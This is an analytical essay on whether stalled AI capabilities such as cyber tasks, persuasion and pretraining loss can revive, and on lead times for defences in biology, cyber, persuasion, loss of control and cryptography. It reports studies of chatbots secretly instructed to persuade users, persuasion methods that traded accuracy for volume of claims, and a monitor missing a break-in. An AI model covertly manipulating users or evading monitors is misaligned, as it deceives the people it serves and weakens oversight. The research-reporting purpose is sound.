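The British cyber tests could make progress appear to stall when it hasn't, because their longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. A model with a horizon of 30 hours and a later one with a horizon of 100 hours would both complete almost every task, so their scores would barely differ. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added tasks meant to extend the reliable range.

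*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects when AI agents will be able to complete a month's or a year's worth of skilled work. Following METR's rule, it leaves out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, where measurements are unreliable. This avoids false precision but excludes the models most likely to show whether growth has sped up.

A funder who sees flat scores in biology or persuasion should check two things before cutting a team: whether the test still contains hard questions that the best models get wrong, and whether the models still fail those questions when given much more computing. The second check matters because raising the token limit 20-fold increased the leading cyber time horizon about sevenfold. On HealthBench, a medical test, AISI found that extra computing made no difference. If models keep failing hard questions even with much more computing, the stall is probably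 real for current models.

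## Can stalled capabilities revive?

A real stall in current models can end when new models arrive, and sometimes even without a new model. By one basic measure, OpenAI's models barely improved for almost three years and then began improving about seven times faster in early 2026. An experiment in 2024 suggested that AI persuasion was near a ceiling, but later experiments found large gains from methods that were not tested in the first one. These cases show that stalled capabilities can revive, but it is much harder to establish how often they do, which a funder also needs to know.

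Developers can restart progress by changing how they train models, training them on new kinds of data, or giving an existing model more computing power and better tools. Some of these methods give more warning than others.

### New training methods

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers check how well it has learned by testing it on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token that actually came next, take the probability p that the model had given it, and average the negative logarithms:

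loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Pretraining loss falls as a model gives the correct token a higher probability. A model that always gave it a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and at 0.6 the loss would be 0.51. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and rewards the model for results such as a working program. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the effects of this later training do not appear in the pretraining loss.

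Reinforcement learning after pretraining can add a lot of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, and anyone tracking only pretraining loss would have missed it.

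Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It links the change to reasoning models, although the dates match only roughly, since those models appeared in late 2024. The timing matches METR's time horizons more closely, because their growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. But both measures were already rising, so reasoning models show that a new method can suddenly speed up growth, which is only indirect evidence that it can restart a capability that has stopped improving.

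Companies can also adopt a new method at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still getting new posts in late 2026, separates the index by developer. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both changes. The data are sparse, but if this is right, a jump at one developer might give a funder about a year's notice of a jump at another.

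Pretraining is a clearer case of a stall followed by fast growth. While reinforcement learning got most of the attention, many people concluded that pretraining had plateaued. Then Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

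It isn't clear that OpenAI had to overcome any real limit. Raschka argues that pretraining never plateaued and had merely become boring. More specifically, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power almost at once. GPT-4.5 gives this explanation some support, because it was a larger model and its loss was already similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came about a year later. Larger models were evidently still better at prediction, even while the company's main models stalled.

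For a funder, gw's explanation is more worrying than a scientific breakthrough would be. A stall caused by engineering trouble looks the same from outside as one caused by a hard limit, and it can end abruptly because improvements pile up in the meantime. Outsiders may also learn of the change late. OpenAI's loss began falling faster in February, but the company did not publish the figures until November.

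The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer and therefore harder to predict, the measure would understate progress, making the stall look worse than it was.

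Faster pretraining has also not produced an equally sharp rise in general capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes show no matching change in trend. METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use additional output. The clearest recorded revival is therefore in a measure of prediction, which matters to a funder only if dangerous abilities follow.

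Some training methods look useless until computing budgets grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with hypothetical figures for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token. It might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but a run with 100,000 times as much computing four times as efficient. A capability could therefore stay flat for years even though researchers had already tested and set aside the method that would revive it.

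### Images and physical data

A model may also be stuck because its training data lack information the task requires. Text contains many descriptions of how to pour a liquid, but few records of the forces and joint positions a robot arm needs to do it. Developers can collect this data by recording people operating robots, or by pairing video with the movements it shows. They can then train a model to output movements as well as words.

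Laboratory work has a similar gap. If a beginner's cell culture keeps dying, a text-only model depends on the beginner to describe the dish, and the beginner may not know that a slight cloudiness matters. A model trained on labelled laboratory photographs could detect the cloudiness from a picture. Leading models already outscore experts on questions about failed biology experiments, so for some users the main remaining obstacle may be getting the facts of the experiment to the model. Removing that obstacle would matter for biological risk because it would help unskilled people most.

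The evidence for this route is weaker than for the other two. A robot's success at a new task shows what it can do now, but not that the ability had stalled or that new data revived it. A better test would be to train two identical models, one with the images or movement recordings and one without, and give both the same tasks. For laboratory troubleshooting, testers could give one model the same problem twice, first with a beginner's written description and then with a photograph. If the photograph made little difference, they could stop treating images as a likely cause of revival.

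Collecting robot data probably gives more warning of a revival than a change in training does. Each recording takes time on a physical machine, and a company that wants millions of them has to buy equipment and hire operators. Photographs can give less warning, because a laboratory or publisher may have accumulated them for years, and a developer who got access to them could use them in the next training run.

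### More computing and better tools

A model can also do better without further training. If it has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. A larger token budget helps partly for the same reason, because within a single run the model can try an idea, drop it if it fails and try another.

GPT-5.5, for example, could not reliably complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's longest cyber tasks within the usual token limit, but it succeeded every time once the testers removed the limit. On its simulated company networks, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens and judged that results would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. It ran its task suite with only simple scaffolding, so better tools could improve results further.

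Extra attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as it is in cyberattacks. Someone giving medical advice rarely gets quick feedback, which may be why additional computation made no difference on the medical test HealthBench. Developers can sometimes create a substitute signal by training a second model to predict which answers will succeed. Researchers have done this for persuasion, as described below.

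This route gives the least warning of the three. An attacker who already has access to a model needs only money or a better program around it, and can get either without any public announcement. It is therefore especially important for a standing team to repeat its tests with a large computing budget.

### The apparent ceiling on persuasion

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, PNAS, March 2025) tested whether bigger models are more persuasive. The experiment ran in April and May 2024 with 25,982 participants and used 720 messages that 24 language models wrote on 10 American political issues. Some participants read one message from a model or a human researcher, then reported how far they agreed with a policy. A control group gave its opinion without reading a message.

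An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), estimates that a message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in model size added about 2.9 points (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of size), so returns to size diminish steeply.

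Even that rate may be too high for the strongest models. The fitted line predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters would beat one with 7 billion by nearly 5 points. But in a direct comparison, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models in the experiment, were not significantly more persuasive than a 7-billion-parameter model. No model significantly outperformed the human writers.

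The researchers suggested that the pattern arose because larger models were better at writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. After they adjusted for this, size no longer had a significant effect. Since the best models already did these things perfectly, making them larger seemed unlikely to help much. The researchers limited this conclusion to single messages and noted that models trained specifically to persuade might exceed the estimated ceiling.

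The persuasion experiment varied the size of the models and gave the open ones the same further training, so it could not measure gains from different training, better instructions or a conversation in which the model answers objections. A funder who knew only the headline could easily have missed this and put persuasion on a list of stalled capabilities.

### Conversation, training and instructions

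Much of the same team tested those things next, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025). They recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments were well under way when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with one of 19 models and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

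Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, the version in the journal *Science*, concludes that further training and instructions matter more than model size or tailoring arguments to the individual. The earlier version allows a comparison in percentage points:

| Change | Additional movement in opinion |
|---|---|
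| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 points |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 points |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of an older version of the same size | 3.5 points |
| Second model chooses the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much pretraining computing | 1.6 points |
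| Second model chooses the most persuasive reply, leading commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Arguments tailored to the individual | 0.4 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.3 points, not significant |

The two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025, are thought to have had about the same amount of pretraining. Yet the average persuasive effect of a conversation rose from 8.6 points with the first to 11.8 with the second, an increase of more than a third in under eight months. By the study's estimate, matching that gain through pretraining alone would take roughly 160 times as much computing power. So persuasion was improving quickly while larger models seemed to offer little more. However, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which change in training was responsible, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

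The researchers trained the second model in the table on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and had it choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The study classes the method as post-training, but the small model itself did not change; it only produced more candidates. The gain therefore also shows what extra computing and a substitute signal can do, and someone with modest resources could copy the method.

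By comparison, the researchers got no significant improvement when they trained models to copy more than 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues. Suitable new data may be necessary to revive some capabilities, but they are evidently not always enough.

The most persuasive methods seem to have worked by filling conversations with factual claims. When told to use evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

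More recent models have beaten stronger baselines. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so judging the whole field by one developer's model could mislead a funder.

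*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments that included 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. AI was reliably more persuasive, even though the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. It kept its lead after the experts had practised against the model that beat them and seen what it would have written at key moments.

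The experts matched the AI only after that coaching, and only when the AI had to write at human speed and length. This suggests that much of its advantage comes from producing a lot of relevant information quickly. The AI also influenced behaviour, and was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

These experiments don't measure how fast AI persuasion is improving. The 2024 experiment compared single AI messages with messages by researchers, while the 2026 experiments compared AI conversations with conversations by experts. Part of the apparent progress comes from this change of format. Isolating progress in the models would require running the same conversation test on each new generation, with similar participants and issues. The evidence so far supports the narrower conclusion that the flat result for model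 size was a poor guide to what AI persuasion could do.

### Persuasion in everyday use

A more persuasive model does harm only if people encounter its arguments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it. Most experiments pay people to talk to the chatbot, so they measure acceptance and provide little evidence about how many people would receive the message in normal life.

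*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested both. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose chatbot the researchers had built. The researchers then divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

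Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In terms of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate can't be distinguished from zero, since its 95% interval runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

The main obstacle was getting basic income into the conversation. The researchers had chosen the subject partly because it relates to everyday topics such as jobs and money, but after five weeks the chatbot had raised it with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The team then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, and by the end the chatbot had raised it with 60%.

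Lack of opportunity cannot explain the whole difference, though. If the chatbot influenced only the 60% of people with whom it discussed the policy, its average effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, which worked in its favor. But even if its effect faded as much over a month as GPT-4o's did in the British study, it would still be more than twice as strong as the covert chatbot's. A covert remark in passing is probably a weak way to persuade someone.

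These results are good evidence that everyday assistants can't easily change political opinions in secret. They are less reassuring about other uses, because a fundraiser or fraudster contacts people directly, without waiting for a suitable moment. The donation experiment also involved openly persuasive conversations. Velez and colleagues argue that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to put customers off. This is plausible for a large AI company that depends on its reputation, but much less so for a criminal using a downloaded model.

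There is therefore still reason to watch persuasion, but growth in measured ability does not by itself justify a full programme. A team should also track how often people have persuasive conversations with AI outside paid studies. If that number rose sharply, the danger could grow even if the models stayed the same.

### How often do stalls end?

People can overestimate how often stalled capabilities revive, because revivals make news while capabilities that stay flat gradually drop out of discussion. Researchers also have little reason to keep running a test whose scores never change. Suppose 20 capabilities stall and five later revive. If people remember all five revivals but only five of the 15 lasting stalls, they will think half of stalls end, when only a quarter do.

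Few of the disappointing results described here would correct this bias. No tested method of tailoring arguments to individuals added more than 1 point to persuasion, and extra computing did not help on HealthBench. Both results show that a particular approach failed over a short period, not that a whole capability stayed flat for years. Anyone drawing up the list at the end of 2025 would have counted even the pretraining stall as lasting.

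To estimate a revival rate, researchers would have to choose the capabilities before knowing what happened to them. They could define a stall in advance, such as a gain of less than 2 percentage points in a year on a test with many hard questions left. They would then track every capability that met the definition by testing new models under the same conditions. They would also test each model with more computing power and better tools, and record when its makers changed its training. The annual revival rate would be the number of revivals divided by the total years the capabilities spent stalled.

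If researchers saw five revivals in a combined 50 years of stalls, the rate would be 10% a year. At a constant rate, a stalled capability would have about a 39% chance of reviving within five years. The rate may not be constant, since a stall might become less likely to end the longer it lasts. One new training method could also revive several capabilities at once, and revivals that share a cause would be little better evidence than a single revival.

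Showing that revivals are rare would take a lot of data. If researchers observe no revivals in n stall-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n a year, using the usual 95% standard. In the earlier example, a small standing team was worth its cost if the chance of revival within five years was between 7.5% and 75%, or about 1.6% to 28% a year. To show that the rate was below 1.6%, researchers would need roughly 190 stall-years without a revival, such as 40 independent capabilities all staying flat for almost five years.

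Until someone collects such data, the reason for a stall is probably a better guide than its length. A capability that has stayed flat despite serious attempts with new training, new data and much more computing is a reasonable candidate for monitoring alone. If researchers have tried only larger models, as they had with persuasion in 2024, the capability should not count as stalled yet. Before deciding whether to cut the team, a funder could pay for a few well-chosen experiments with new training and new data, which would cost far less than a full defence.

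## How long it takes to build expertise in each risk domain

Experiments can help a funder judge whether a stalled capability might revive, but the harm from a wrong guess depends on how fast people can respond. When preparing takes longer than the warning time, work has to begin before the first clear sign of growth, by at least the difference.

A capability at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level, as in the earlier example, reaches that level after four doublings. The British institute's first two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks were 8 months and 4.7 months, which give warning times of 32 months and about 19 months. A 30-month programme that starts at the first sign of growth would finish two months early at the slower rate. At the faster rate it would finish 11 months late, when the capability would be about five times the dangerous level.

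If the funder's staff spend three months checking that the growth is real before they release any money, that delay exceeds even the two-month margin, and the programme is late in both cases.

Lead time consists mainly of recruiting people, training them, building tests, and putting defences in place. These invented figures show how a 30-month programme might be divided among those stages, and what changes if a small team has already done some of the work.

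| Step | Starting from nothing | With a small trained team and working tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | 6 months | 6 months |
| Training | 9 months | done, and newcomers learn on the job |
| Building tests | 6 months | done |
| Putting defences in place | 9 months | 9 months |
| Total | 30 months | 15 months |

With the small team, the programme is ready almost four months early instead of 11 months late. In the table, each step starts only after the previous one ends. This is too pessimistic for some programmes, since a team can often build tests while it is still hiring. Extra money can speed up hiring by paying for recruiters and higher salaries, but it can't speed up the growth of a cell culture or a regulator's review.

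### Biology

Biology probably has the longest lead times, because people have to build laboratories, get them approved and test treatments on living things. Boston University won federal funding in 2003 for a laboratory that could handle the most dangerous viruses. The building was finished in 2008, but lawsuits and safety reviews delayed final permission for that work until late 2017. Few projects face so much opposition, but Britain's planned AI biosecurity laboratory still can't be relied on to help with a danger that might arrive in 2028.

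People can move much faster when the groundwork exists. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine less than 11 months later. But researchers had already spent decades on messenger RNA, the technology behind that vaccine, and years on related coronaviruses. The RECOVERY trial, which compared treatments in British hospitals, enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and by June had found that dexamethasone, a steroid, saved lives. It relied on research staff the health service already employed across the country. A funder who assumed that biology needs only 11 months of lead time, and so left the field unstaffed, would remove the preparation that made that speed possible.

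Training specialists takes even longer than testing treatments. An American doctorate in biology usually takes five or six years, so anyone who needs more virologists within two years has to hire people who are already trained.

### Cybersecurity

Recruiting and training take less time in cybersecurity than in biosecurity because cybersecurity is already a profession with millions of workers. Anthropic could move 150 engineers to security work after its models broke into computer systems, but no funder could find 150 experienced biosecurity researchers that quickly.

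Getting defences into the systems that need them is the slow part. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter predicting that AI attacks would become more numerous and more complicated in the coming months. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that AI is helping defenders fix weaknesses "that have accumulated for years". NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a blunter statement from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries: "The timeline is not years, it is months". AI companies have some interest in making their products seem powerful, but the British test results also support these warnings.

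If there are only months of warning, a defence has to be nearly ready before the warning comes. An organisation is nearly ready if it keeps a list of its software and can install a patch in days. An organisation running old equipment that the maker no longer supports isn't ready, and hiring more security researchers elsewhere won't help it much. Money for replacing old systems is therefore most useful before an emergency, even though finding new flaws seems more exciting to fund.

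### Persuasion

Measuring persuasion takes large experiments on people. The study of single political messages took about 11 months from the start of data collection to publication, recruitment for the later study of conversations took about half a year, and the test of covert persuasion ran for 12 weeks. A new team would also have to design its study, get ethical approval and build the software. Its first result could easily take a year, and by then the models it tested would be out of date.

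A team that already has the software and an approved design could test a new model in weeks. This is probably the easiest large reduction in lead time available in any of the four domains, because most of the delay comes from preparation that a team needs to do only once.

How long a defence would take is much harder to estimate, because nobody has built one that is known to stop large-scale AI persuasion. Legislation offers a rough comparison. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which includes a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and many of its duties applied only later. A funder who expects legislation to be part of the defence should allow several years. Even then, a disclosure rule might not achieve much, because openly persuasive chatbots still change people's minds.

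### Loss of control

Some defences against loss of control are quick to develop. Anthropic took only weeks to discover that one of its monitors had missed a break-in, and why. New ways of training models take far longer to develop because each stage of research depends on the one before.

Training models on human feedback, for example, took about four and a half years to go from first demonstration to commercial product. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour was better. OpenAI researchers applied the idea to short pieces of text in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. In January 2022 the company used it for models that follow instructions, and it is now a standard part of chatbot training. More money might have shortened this, but the researchers also had to wait for language models good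 enough to be worth training this way.

Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control AI systems much more capable than people. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems, then disbanded the team responsible within a year. The four years were a target, so they are weak evidence of how long the work takes. A funder who delays this research until models clearly resist control is betting, with almost no evidence, that the remaining stages are few and short.

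### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Cryptography is the best-documented example of a slow defence. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Both are moving their own systems to newer algorithms in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

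These weaknesses differ from ordinary software flaws because they lie in the mathematics. Much of online security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. Two computers use them to agree on a secret key over an open network, and a phone uses them to check that an update came from its maker. If someone finds a much faster way to solve one of these problems, the algorithms that rely on it can't be patched, and everyone who uses them has to switch to algorithms based on different mathematics.

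A suitable replacement exists only because people started preparing for another danger. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break the public-key algorithms then in use. The American standards agency NIST published its first three replacements, known as post-quantum standards, in August 2024. According to Fierce Sensors' *With post-quantum cryptography standards published, what's next?*, they took eight years to develop. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new standards don't share the weaknesses their models found.

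*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), written by NIST staff, estimates that full integration of a new algorithm can take 10 to 20 years after the standard is published. Companies have to build the algorithm into products, customers have to buy them, and technicians have to fit them into existing networks. Much of this happens in sequence. For example, a bank's website can't use a new kind of digital signature until the organisations that issue its certificates support it, and those organisations may need new hardware to store the keys, which are often larger.

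Several organisations now plan to finish sooner:

| Organisation | Earlier target | Current target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | several years away | first half of 2027 | Anthropic |
| Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites | 2029 | 2027 | Cloudflare |
| US federal agencies, most valuable systems | 2035 | end of 2030 for agreeing keys, end of 2031 for signatures | Cybersecurity Dive |
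| British organisations | none listed | 2031 for urgent upgrades, 2035 for everything | NCSC |

The American government's 2035 target came from a May 2022 memorandum, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). A June 2026 executive order replaced it and, Cybersecurity Dive reports, also requires a pilot on some of NIST's own computers by the end of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, gives organisations until 2028 just to identify what needs upgrading and make a plan. Cloudflare (2026) changed its target two days before the AI companies' announcement, citing research accelerated by AI.

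These dates are good evidence that urgency can shorten a lead time. The federal deadlines come six to seven years after the first standards, well below NIST's usual range. But the dates are promises, and the shortest timelines come from technology companies that control most of their own systems and have many engineers. Cloudflare had been working on the change for almost a decade. A water company with thousands of old control devices can't copy that schedule. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a security executive expects the greatest difficulty in critical infrastructure and among organisations short of money and staff. The executive's company sells products for the transition, but the National Security Agency (NSA) makes a related point when it tells operators to identify equipment they cannot patch.

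If nobody had worried about quantum computers, the search for new algorithms might have begun only in 2026. Eight years of design would then have produced standards in 2034, and adoption at the pace of the new federal deadlines would have finished in about 2040. This is one of the better arguments for working on dangers before they seem close. The early work also helped partly by luck, because the new standards would have been useless against the AI discoveries if the old and new algorithms had relied on the same mathematics.

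#### How much warning was there?

In July 2026, Anthropic published two smaller results its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also describes a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a single shared key. Neither result affected any system in use. Anyone watching AI's ability in cryptography could have treated the results as the first clear sign that it was growing.

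That would put the warning time at about four months, but it could have been less, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries and may have found the more serious weaknesses before the public heard about the smaller ones. Either way, an organisation that started a migration in July could not have expected to finish it by December.

The deadline can be even earlier for secret information. An attacker can copy encrypted data today and keep it until someone finds a way to read it. If medical records must stay private for 10 years and a hospital needs 5 years to change its cryptography, it has to start 15 years before anyone can break the old algorithm. If it starts later, it can protect new records but not the ones an attacker has already copied.

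The replacements might also need replacing one day. Days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the three new standards, and said it was somewhat less confident in them over the long run. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that the new attacks need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run. Otto's article connects the NSA's advisory to this research, but Anthropic and OpenAI later said the government had been referring to other, unpublished findings of theirs that were unrelated to the lattice research.

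The practical response is to make algorithms easier to replace, which specialists call crypto-agility. An organisation that knows where it uses each algorithm, and can switch without rebuilding its systems, can respond faster to any future weakness. Funders could look for similar investments in other domains, such as better ventilation. It reduces the spread of many airborne viruses, so it's useful even if nobody can predict which one will come next.

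### Ord on early and late work

People who start early may prepare for the wrong thing. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) names five considerations that affect when work is most valuable, and only one, *nearsightedness*, favours waiting. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early researchers may study the wrong risk, choose the wrong method, or do something others would have done anyway.

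The other four favour an early start. *Course setting* means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction, which is more valuable before people have spent years pursuing it. *Self-improvement* covers education and better organisation, which bring benefits for longer if they start sooner. *Growth* means doing work now that makes more work possible later, such as recruiting several researchers. *Serial depth* applies when one stage must finish before the next can start.

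Ord thought it quite plausible that nearsightedness made specific research worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. These were guesses, and they depended on the danger being far away. Ord cited an expert survey with a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and recommended building general resources for a decade, which ended in 2024, before turning to specific risks. Researchers can now test models that find flaws in software and outperform skilled human persuaders, so nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to delay work on those capabilities.

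It is still a good reason to be cautious about stalled capabilities. A funder who doesn't know which one will revive, or how, should prefer preparations that are useful in many cases, such as training people to design tests or keeping a trial network ready. A large stockpile of one drug is riskier.

Serial depth was the consideration Ord was least certain about. The business examples Ord knew of suggested that it mattered over a couple of years at most. The history of post-quantum cryptography suggests that the period can be much longer, at least when work must pass through standards committees, factories and customers. Some of those eight years were valuable in themselves, because cryptographers trust an algorithm only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

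### Is a five-year project worth starting?

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, that slow projects can still be worthwhile even if dangerous AI could arrive within a few years. Experts differ so much about when AI will transform the world that Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% chance that the date falls between 3 and 100 years from now.

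A book takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to plan, write, publish and find readers. Ord gives a 1-in-5 chance that transformative AI comes within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if it were sure to be in time. The same reasoning applies to a doctorate, a new research field or a career change. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it would remain their best about half the time once they allowed for AI's arrival.

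For a funder choosing among risk domains, 80% could be too high. A biological capability might become dangerous well before AI transforms the world, leaving a five-year programme less time than Ord allows for a book. The figure could also be too low, because Ord counts a project as worthless if it comes too late, while a vaccine factory that opens a year after the first engineered outbreak could still save many lives.

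In a reply beneath the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, whom 80,000 Hours introduces as chief scientist at Redwood Research, seems to accept that AI's arrival date is very uncertain, but thinks most people should still focus on an early one. Greenblatt thinks each person's work has more leverage if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will be greater, and plans made now will better fit a world that looks more like today's. Greenblatt also expects work aimed at an early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and doubts that work aimed at a late arrival would hold up as well if AI comes early.

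Greenblatt and Ord also disagree about probabilities. Greenblatt gives roughly a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. A 50% chance would halve the value of a five-year project, though Ord uses a different milestone, and automated AI research might come before it.

A simple comparison shows how much each disagreement matters. Suppose a quick project achieves k units of good if AI arrives within five years and 0.8 units if it comes later, since some of the work goes out of date. A slow project achieves nothing if AI arrives within five years and v units if it comes later. If p is the chance of an early arrival, the slow project is better when:

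v > 0.8 + k × p/(1 − p)

| Chance of AI within five years | Leverage if AI comes early (k) | How much the slow project must achieve (v) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 3 | 1.55 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 3.8 |

With Ord's probability, a slow project can fairly easily overcome even threefold leverage, because Ord says that a person's best option is often several times better than the next. With Greenblatt's probability and the same leverage, a slow project has to be exceptional. How well quick work transfers matters less. In the last row, v would fall to 3 if quick work became useless after five years and rise to 4 if it kept its full value.

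Leverage therefore matters, but Greenblatt's case for it is incomplete. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, recommends estimating each scenario's leverage separately from its probability. Greater danger increases leverage only if people can still do something about it. With one year left, a new team might accomplish almost nothing, even on a neglected subject. Ord partly agrees with Greenblatt, noting that safety work is likely to be more neglected now than later, which can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

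A funder with many grants can plan for several dates at once. It could put most of its money into work that produces results within two years and still train some biologists who would be ready by 2031. Individuals have a harder choice, because someone halfway through a doctorate can't also be fully available for an emergency.

### Can AI shorten the lead time?

Perhaps a funder can safely wait because AI will soon do much of the research. The evidence for this is strongest where a computer can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues studied AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

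If this carries over to larger models, it could greatly shorten the time between finding a specific fault and fixing it. But someone had already identified and defined the ten failures and built tests that showed whether a method worked. In a domain without good tests, that preparation might be most of the work.

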